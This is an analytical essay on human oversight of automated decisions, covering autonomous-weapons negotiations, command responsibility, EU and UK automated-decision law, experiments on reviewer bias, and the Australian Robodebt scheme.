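International law has no rule more specific than this. States met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, explained beforehand that they would discuss a possible basis for an agreement on autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on such an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations to limit machines' ability to kill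 without human control or accountability.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By the last morning, both were gone from the text. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but accepted that it might also be seen as falling short.

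### Command responsibility

The law of war does have a rule about superiors who did not decide on a killing themselves. Under *command responsibility*, a commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's crimes if three conditions hold:

1. The commander had effective control over the subordinate.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that the subordinate was committing a crime or was about to.
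3. The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime or punish it.

The statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Israel has joined, uses this version. It is stricter than the similar rule attributed to Umar about governors whose wrongs he had heard of, because a commander who should have known cannot avoid responsibility by making sure he isn't told.

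Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that when the subordinate is a machine, the commander has no crime to prevent or punish, because a robot has no criminal intent and so cannot commit one. A prosecutor could still charge the commander directly, as the person who used the weapon. That works if the commander meant to hit civilians, and it may work if the commander took a risk that no reasonable officer would take, but it fails for an honest mistake. As Crootof puts it, nobody should be criminally liable for a wartime act if nobody acted wilfully, but that leaves a loophole for accidents. The UN mission evidently thinks that Minab may not be covered by that loophole, though it is hard to judge what the attackers knew without the Pentagon's findings.

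Crootof proposes creating ways to compensate civilians for accidents in war, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Islamic history has a well-known precedent. Khalid ibn al-Walid, one of the Prophet's commanders, killed captives of the Banu Jadhima tribe who had tried, in the wrong words, to say that they had accepted Islam. In al-Bukhari's report, the Prophet raised his hands and twice declared before God that he was innocent of what Khalid had done. Ibn Hisham's biography adds that he sent Ali to pay blood money for the dead and replace the tribe's property, down to a dog's bowl. The Prophet had not ordered the killings and did not accept guilt for them, but he acknowledged them at once and paid compensation. He also left Khalid in command, so the story supports compensating victims more than punishing commanders.

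### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what kind of human control would be worth having. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is neither enough for control nor always necessary. They adapt a theory of free will in which people control their actions when they respond to reasons and the action is their own. A system is under meaningful human control, in their view, if it meets two conditions:

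- *Tracking*: the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant moral reasons. If there is a good reason not to attack, the system does not attack.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may justly blame them for its effects.

These conditions explain the 2003 accidents rather well. The Patriot software responded to speed and direction, but the reason not to shoot at the Tornado was that it was British, so tracking failed even though a crew was in the loop. The crew did not know how loosely the software defined a missile, and the engineers who did know were not in Kuwait, so it is doubtful whether any one person passed the tracing test. At Minab, the best reason not to attack was in a database not connected to the one used for targets.

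One objection to tracking is that people disagree about which reasons are relevant. A commander may think destroying a base justifies risking a school next to it, but the children's parents will disagree. A practical objection is that nobody can list in advance every reason that might count against an attack, although engineers can test whether software responds to a particular reason, such as a hospital's marking.

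A different objection to tracing is that a software designer in Denver may understand the system perfectly and accept that people could blame them, yet never face a court, a superior or a bereaved family. The shepherd hadith is stricter because it requires the person with authority to answer. Tracing would at least rule out a director who buys a system without understanding it.

### Accepting the blame in advance

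*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) replies to Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon does, since its makers and commanders could not predict its actions and punishing a machine is pointless. Champagne and Tonkens agree that someone must be responsible for every act in war. They propose that a person of high enough standing should accept responsibility beforehand, even with no other causal link to what the weapon does. Under this "blank check", the officer gets the prestige of a high post and in return agrees to face the consequences of whatever happens.

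This is the purest form of the authorization view. If a named general had signed for every target that Maven recommended, the families in Minab would have known on the first day who had to answer to them. Requiring a senior person to sign also keeps the blame away from junior operators, who would otherwise be the moral crumple zone.

The standard objection is that agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If a man offers to go to prison for his brother's theft, a court that accepts jails someone who stole nothing. In a close parallel, Qur'an 29:12 describes unbelievers who tell believers to follow their way and promise to carry their sins, and it denies that they will carry any of them. Jurists made a similar distinction in the law of guarantees. A guarantor can take on another person's debt, but the Hanafis, for instance, did not let a guarantor suffer a fixed penalty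 in the offender's place. So a general could validly promise to pay for a weapon's mistakes but could not relieve anyone else of guilt.

The next verse makes the proposal look better, because it says that those who made the promise will carry their own burdens and others besides. Commentators usually take the other burdens to be the guilt of having led people astray, which the leaders did themselves. By the same reasoning, a general who signs for a weapon without finding out how it errs does wrong in signing, and the deaths that follow make the wrong worse. Champagne and Tonkens do not require the general to have any causal link to the deaths, but a general whose signature puts the weapon into service has one anyway. Their proposal is much weaker if the signature is a formality and the weapon would have gone into service without it.

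### Islamic law and the lack of legal capacity

The most direct argument against autonomous weapons in Islamic law concerns *ahliyya*, the legal capacity to hold rights and duties and to perform acts that count in law:

1. A fighter may kill only those whom the law allows him to kill. In a hadith in both al-Bukhari and Muslim, the Prophet saw a woman's body after a battle and forbade the killing of women and children.
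2. Telling the two groups apart is a duty, and only a mukallaf can carry out a duty.
3. A machine is not a mukallaf, as the scholars at Doha who wrote about legal capacity agreed.
4. Therefore a machine may not decide whom to kill, even if it would choose correctly.

The last step recalls al-Mawardi's unqualified judge, whose rulings are void even when they are right.

If the argument ruled out every weapon that lacks legal capacity, it would rule out arrows. Jurists also accepted the mangonel, a siege engine that threw stones over city walls and could not be aimed at one person. Ibn Qudamah holds that if a stone flies back and kills someone, the men who pulled the ropes are liable because they were the direct agents, and the man who placed the stone in the sling is not. Since the engine lacks legal capacity, he looks for the responsible person among the crew, and he never treats that lack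 as a difficulty.

The jurists also ruled on killers that pick their own victims, which matters because a defender of the argument will reply that an autonomous weapon does this and a mangonel's stone did not. In Hanbali law, a man who shuts someone in a small space with a lion commits murder if the lion kills that person, even though the lion chose to attack and had no legal capacity. When the thing that kills lacks capacity, the person who set it to work is responsible, but this alone does not show that setting it to work is always forbidden.

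The argument proves only that a human must distinguish between people whom fighters may attack and people whom they may not. Supervised use can meet this requirement if people make the distinction beforehand and the machine only applies it. A commander who closes an area to all aircraft, tells every friendly unit and then lets a gun fire at anything that flies in has already made most of the distinction. The Patriot crews in 2003 worked in very different conditions. Thousands of friendly flights passed overhead, and the definition of a missile was broad enough to include a Tornado jet.

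It is much harder to distinguish targets beforehand when they are people. The Qur'an (4:94) commands believers who go out to fight to verify, and not to dismiss someone who offers them peace. Usama ibn Zayd killed an enemy who had professed Islam at the last moment, and explained that the man had only been afraid of his weapon. The Prophet asked whether he had opened the man's heart to see. A fighter's status can change in the second before the shot, so nobody can determine it when switching on a machine. A supervisor with a veto could satisfy the verse only if they saw the person clearly and had time to stop the shot, so ten seconds in front of a screen full of symbols would not be enough.

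According to +972, the officers who approved Lavender's targets verified only that each target was a man. The objection to what they did has to rest on the duty to verify, not on the argument from capacity, since they had full legal capacity.

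## European rules requiring a human reviewer, and tests of reviewers

In the European Union, a bank may not normally let a computer refuse someone a loan by itself. This rule comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU has applied since May 2018. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the article applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person.

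A firm may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law permits it. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 22 therefore sometimes allows human involvement to begin only after the decision, which the per-decision view rules out.

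The word "solely" also leaves a loophole. Read literally, the article would not cover a bank that paid a clerk to approve every refusal without reading it, much as patients say Cigna's doctors did with PxDx. Green (2021) warns in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules give organisations a reason to add a superficial reviewer.

### When a credit score is a decision

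The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and supplies them to banks. A lender turned down an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after seeing a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said its customers made the decisions.

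The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected that defence. In the passage quoted by the law firm Michalsons, the Court held that producing a score is itself automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. A poor SCHUFA score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that involving bank staff made no difference because they nearly always followed the score. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know it exists.

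The Court worried that nobody would have to explain the refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could have asked only the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The zakat office's director was in the same position as the bank when dealing with the widow.

The Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it, and the rate of agreement is a crude test. If a score is right about 98 of 100 applicants, a careful clerk who reads every file will follow it about 98 times, only slightly less often than a clerk who reads nothing and follows it every time. A judge could learn more from how long each clerk spent on a file. The Court sent OQ's case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption for credit scoring applied.

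### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Unlike Article 22, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, describes what a human reviewer must be able to do for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or determine who is eligible for essential public benefits. The zakat office's system would probably count as high-risk if a European public authority ran it.

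Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that supplies a high-risk system must make it possible for the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output in a particular case
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

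The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the organisation that uses the system its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These articles address information and power, two of the three things that nominal oversight can lack, but neither mentions the third, time. An office that gave its officers ninety seconds per file would be giving them little "support" in the ordinary sense, but it could argue that it had trained them and let them overrule the system. The provision on automation bias is also modest, because people can know about the bias and still have it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

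*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop and Article 14 as requiring one on the loop. It argues that a human on the loop may protect people better, since a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without thinking is not overseeing them. This is plausible if the person on the loop has enough time and information to intervene. The Patriot crews had little information and only ten seconds to act.

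Article 14 comes closest to the per-decision view in its rule on remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Al-Mawardi described a similar arrangement, in which two ministers could act only when they agreed. But the requirement does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those authorities are likely to be among the main users of such systems, so the exception could cover more uses than the requirement does.

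None of these duties applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a law delaying them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed because companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. The Omnibus appears not to have changed the wording of Article 14, since the Commission labels new and amended passages in its consolidated text and that article has no such labels.

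### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so a British bank can no longer avoid the rules by having a clerk approve every decision without reading it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

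The rules themselves are looser, though. A British firm may generally let software make significant decisions alone if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The restrictions are tighter for sensitive data, such as data on health and religious belief. An application for zakat will usually reveal the applicant's religion, and often an illness in the family, so a British charity that distributes zakat would probably need explicit consent or a specific legal basis before letting software decide alone.

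On 31 March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), that tries to explain what "meaningful" involvement requires. According to Inside Privacy, the draft says that a reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. It also says that designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement, because the designer's work is over before any real decision and cannot directly influence a specific outcome.

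On the ICO's view, a director who sets careful criteria in advance has not judged any of the individual cases, contrary to the argument that the director has judged many at once. But British law mostly permits decisions that nobody has judged, as long as people can challenge them, so the director could accept the ICO's view and still leave the system running.

The guidance may change. In August, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

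### Experiments on reviewers

Automation bias is either failing to act because a machine raised no alarm or following its advice when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, is ignoring advice that is better than one's own judgment. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals could avoid both faults when an AI gave discriminatory advice.

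In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game about repaying money, then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used each person's gender and nationality, among other facts, while a "fair" model left those two out. The researchers showed 1,411 bankers and human resources staff twelve pairs of these people and asked them to choose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair model's advice, and a third saw the generic model's advice with a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

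The professionals followed the two models equally often, but not very often. Even when a model graded one candidate two points above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Yet the generic model still changed the outcomes, so people can evidently distrust a model and still adopt its biases. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over men. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians.

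Participants had a few euros at stake and never met a candidate, so the experiment may exaggerate how casually professionals decide. But an American study had a similar result. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 people screening applicants for 16 kinds of job mirrored the racial bias in an AI's recommendations, even when the bias was moderate.

The most worrying experiment for an office that might wrongly refuse people is about school marks. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise wrongly marked five out of ten. A list showed which of the pupil's answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the right mark was eight in one version and two in the other. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that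 an AI had. The label made no clear difference when the mark was too generous. When it was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it chose marks further from the right one. Their error was 22 per cent larger in the researchers' regression, although the raw averages differed by less (1.59 points against 1.39).

In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and participants who liked AI also corrected fewer. The explanations that the zakat officers must give their supervisor are the same kind of extra work.

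Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following bad AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to agreeing with the AI 67 times, correcting 29 of their own mistakes and abandoning 38 correct judgments. Time pressure did not make them follow bad advice more often, but when they followed it under time pressure, their estimates were further off. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed an AI's incorrect advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the general public. This suggests that some groups review better than others, but doesn't show whether the cadets' training was the reason.

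The broadest evidence is slightly older: *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which gave the human the final decision. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when the human was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

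Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which an AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks. People recognised 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. AI models have improved a great deal since 2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI outperformed people, than the birds.

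### When review helps

A simple model explains much of this pattern. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. If every error costs the same, review helps only when

*e × d > (1 − e) × f*

The left side is the errors that review removes and the right side is the errors it adds. Suppose the zakat office's reviewers catch half of the system's errors (*d* = 50%) and spoil three in every hundred correct decisions (*f* = 3%). With 600 applications a day, the results are as follows:

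| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 5.7% | 34 | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| 20% | 120 | 60 | 14 | 74 |

Review doubles the number of mistakes when the error rate is 2 per cent, and removes more than a third of them when it is 20 per cent. It breaks even at an error rate of *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), or 3 ÷ 53, which is about 5.7 per cent.

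The bird experiment shows how good reviewers can be. The AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time, and people raised its accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. But as systems improve, reviewers have to make fewer mistakes of their own to raise accuracy. If a system is wrong once in 200 decisions, a reviewer who catches half of its errors must spoil fewer than one correct decision in about 400 to improve the results. A reviewer who signs everything unread has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so the office pays a salary for reviews that don't change the outcomes.

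In the model, it also matters which decisions people review. Suppose the system refuses 200 of the 600 applicants, including 12 who should have been paid. Its error rate among refusals is 6 per cent, just above the break-even point. If the two officers reviewed only refusals, they would have four and a half minutes for each instead of ninety seconds. At the same *d* and *f*, they would correct six wrongful refusals and wrongly pay between five and six other families.

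Turning away a destitute family does more harm than paying one that could have managed, but the model gives the two errors equal weight. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, reviewing the refusals prevents about three times as much harm as it causes. The American laws on insurance likewise concentrate human review on refusals.

*d* and *f* also vary with the circumstances. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The Patriot crews' experience suggests that a reviewer who has seen no errors for weeks may also make less effort. Review can also affect *e*. A supplier that knows officers record its mistakes has a reason to fix them, but one that expects officers to catch everything may test less carefully.

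The model's largest omission is the applicant's claim to be heard, to which it gives no value. According to Abu Dawud's report, when the Prophet sent Ali to Yemen as a judge, he told him not to decide between two parties until he had heard the second as he had heard the first. An applicant for zakat is not a party to a lawsuit, but the same reasoning applies fairly well. The widow may know something that is not in her file, and even if it changes nothing, she has told somebody who could have changed the outcome. European and British law protect this interest through the rights to comment and contest. The model also gives no weight to al-Mawardi's rule about unqualified judges.

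### Green's argument and the replies

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that reviewers are often bad at their job, and that requiring them can do harm by making faulty systems look safe. Officials who would never let a doubtful algorithm decide alone will buy it if a human makes the final decision. If the human cannot correct it, the public gets the faulty algorithm and a false sense of security.

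One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The court was concerned about the program's errors and biases, so it required warnings and relied on judges to use their discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to show a judge the score unless it can improve sentences, which it can do only by changing some of them.

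In another example, police in Detroit wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to a crime. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers deserved more of the blame, because they had chosen to use the system.

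The model supports Green here. Suppose two officers independently check each match, as Article 14 would require without its exception for police, and each has the same *d* and *f* as the zakat reviewers. Of 100 matches, 96 are wrong, and both officers confirm 24 of those, along with almost all of the four correct ones. Review has removed 72 errors, which is a great improvement by the model's standard. But about six in seven confirmed matches are still wrong, so the fact that review helps does not mean that anyone should use the system.

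Green proposes moving the main check to the decision to adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify adoption in writing, with experiments showing that its staff can catch the errors they are supposed to catch, and then obtain public approval. For decisions that need individual discretion, he would use an algorithm only if research showed that it improved human judgment, and not at all if it was untrustworthy. For routine decisions with a reliable algorithm, he thinks too much human involvement could make things worse.

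This is close to the authorization view with a strict test of "knowingly", and it partly resembles al-Mawardi's advice to test a judge before appointing him. It would also have caught the Detroit system, which review could not have made accurate. It is weaker on individual cases, because the public can approve a system that is right about most families but wrongly refuses one.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms may also be too strong. He cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better training and design could help. Defenders of review can say that most organisations have never seriously tried to make it work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight has to be deliberate, with people assigned to the role, trained for it and supported by suitable tools. After its own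 discouraging results, the Joint Research Centre similarly recommends clear guidance on when to override an AI, and data showing decision-makers how well they perform and where they may be biased, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

Several recent studies support this reply. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. The reviewer's information also matters. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' diagnoses on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. An officer who telephones the widow has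 that kind of information, unlike one who sees only the system's recommendation.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, found a cheaper way to improve review at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. They randomly divided 553 workers into three groups. One had to accept the AI's restocking orders, one could change them freely, and one could reduce the order for at most two products per machine. Workers who could change orders freely cut stock by 1.95 per cent, but sales fell by 1.19 per cent. Workers with the limit cut stock by 1.28 per cent without reducing sales, because they chose their changes more carefully.

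In the model's terms, the limit probably lowered *f* by more than it lowered *d*. Such a limit would be hard to justify in a zakat office, because an officer who had used up the quota would have to leave a family without money that the officer believed it was owed. A worker who has used both changes leaves only a few surplus drinks in a machine.

The most hopeful reply is that people may work better with AI when they learn whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. Only ten included conditions in which people got this feedback. When people got an explanation of the AI's advice but no feedback, the person and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both an explanation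 and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. No paper had varied the feedback within one experiment, so the difference could have another cause.

Feedback is also harder to get in an office than in a laboratory. A bank learns when a borrower fails to repay, but it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. A zakat office usually won't hear what happened to the families it turned away, some of whom will not appeal. To teach its officers which refusals were wrong, it would have to send someone to visit a sample of those families.

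## Robodebt, a system that ran without case-by-case review

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits, many of whom owed nothing. Officials designed the scheme and a cabinet committee approved it. The system then raised debts largely without anyone reviewing individual cases. On the authorization view, that could have been acceptable if the people who approved the scheme had known what it did and had answered for the results.

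The lawyer Raymond Sun points out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. It compared two numbers and did a division, without any machine learning. But the authorization view depends on what people know about a system, and division is much easier to understand than a language model. If ministers and officials could not knowingly authorize Robodebt, they are unlikely to do better with AI.

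### Income averaging

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show only a person's total earnings over the period the employer reported, which is often the whole year.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights, and lawfully receives the full benefit. Robodebt divided A$13,000 by 26 and assumed she had earned A$500 every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), she seems to have been overpaid A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. A 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

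Averaging works for people whose pay never changes, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, noted in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't line up. A zakat office that averaged a fisherman's income would refuse him in the months when he caught nothing.

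### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, describes the older process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest discrepancies. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply payment details.

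From September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week, about fifty times the old pace. The comparison is rough because the older figure counts finished reviews and the newer one counts first letters. The government had planned 866,857 reviews over three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. If a proper review takes three hours, 20,000 a week would need 1,600 full-time officers. The savings depended on doing without these officers, and the government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

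Recipients now had to do the officers' work by going online to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

Anyone who did not reply received a debt based on averaging. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most people would receive an averaged debt. Some people who did reply confirmed that their yearly income total was right, without knowing that the system would spread it over the whole year. By late January 2017, the system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

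Robodebt made people disprove debts that the state claimed they owed. This reversed the rule in a hadith that al-Bayhaqi recorded, under which the person who makes a claim must prove it and the person who denies it need only swear an oath.

### Who knew that averaging was unlawful

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, heard about the idea in October 2014 and asked its own lawyers about it. In November, they said they doubted that averaging was consistent with the law. LSJ reports that there is no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

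In February 2015, officials told ministers Marise Payne and Scott Morrison in a memo that the scheme would need a change in the law. Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the memo on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on that change. By 3 March the departments had a draft cabinet proposal in which they did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

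The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that deliberate deception was behind this reversal. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told officers at Social Services that the revised scheme would not involve averaging, which he knew was false.

Holmes describes a series of later warnings:

- In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the Minister for Human Services that averaging was producing wrong debts. The government attacked its critics in the media.
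- In early 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked Social Services for its legal advice. Officials supplied a new opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman pressed them, they handed over the 2014 advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. His report in April accepted that the scheme followed the law, and ministers went on citing it.
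- Members of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those people's cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so few people noticed.
- In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it.

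Two people then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that averaging by itself could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, fifteen months after the Clayton Utz draft.

### Whether the minister should have asked

Holmes and the Anti-Corruption Commission disagree about Morrison, and their disagreement bears on what "knowingly" means in the authorization view. Holmes reasoned that a minister who learns in February that a scheme needs a new law, and in March receives a proposal stating the opposite, has to ask why. She concluded that Morrison, by not asking, allowed the cabinet to be misled.

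The Anti-Corruption Commission did not think Morrison was at fault. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio that year. The heads of both departments had vouched for it, and ministers on the committee mostly read the Department of Finance's summaries and paid little attention to the attached proposals. The Commission thinks that if Morrison had asked, his department would probably have told him it now understood how the scheme complied with the law, and he could reasonably have accepted that. Morrison (2026) welcomed this conclusion in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*.

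The Anti-Corruption Commission considered whether Morrison acted dishonestly and concluded that he did not. But the authorization view requires more than honesty. On the account most favourable to him, Morrison took the scheme to the cabinet without knowing that it broke the law, and the committee worked too fast for him to find out. His approval was nominal in much the same way as a Cigna doctor's signature on fifty denials, but it covered hundreds of thousands of debts.

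A defender of the authorization view can reply that Robodebt is therefore no counterexample, since nobody with the power to approve it did so knowingly. That is fair, but the same reply could be used to excuse any failure, because after a disaster somebody always turns out not to have known something important. The view is useful only if it includes a test that people can apply before the system starts, such as a written opinion from an independent lawyer.

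### Three explanations

Sun sums up the royal commission's message as a call for a human in the loop. Under the older process, an officer who obtained the woman's payment records from her employer would have seen at once that she owed nothing, which supports his view.

But people handled the cases in the scheme's first version, which Services Australia (formerly Human Services) lists as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". Staff worked through the files in 2015, and when someone didn't respond, they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt. Under the model of when review helps, these officers would have caught few of the system's errors, because they applied the same rule to the same figures. The requirement to look for evidence had protected people in the past, and a human reviewer who doesn't have to look for any is poor protection. The tribunal members did look for evidence and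 found the mistake, but their rulings helped only the people who had appealed.

The per-decision side has a better argument from scale. Officers applying the same unlawful rule, who could manage only 20,000 files a year, would have harmed far fewer people than a system that sent that many letters in a week. Slow review limits the damage a bad rule can do, even if the reviewers don't notice the problem.

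Ignorance of the law best explains how the scheme began. The Anti-Corruption Commission thinks that with competent independent advice, the cabinet would very likely have approved the scheme only with a new law, if at all. Holmes adds that such a law would have met strong opposition because it would have had to change people's entitlements for past years. But ignorance explains much less well why the scheme continued after 2017, when officials had plenty of warnings. According to the Goulburn Post, Holmes found that Christian Porter, a later Minister for Social Services, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it held.

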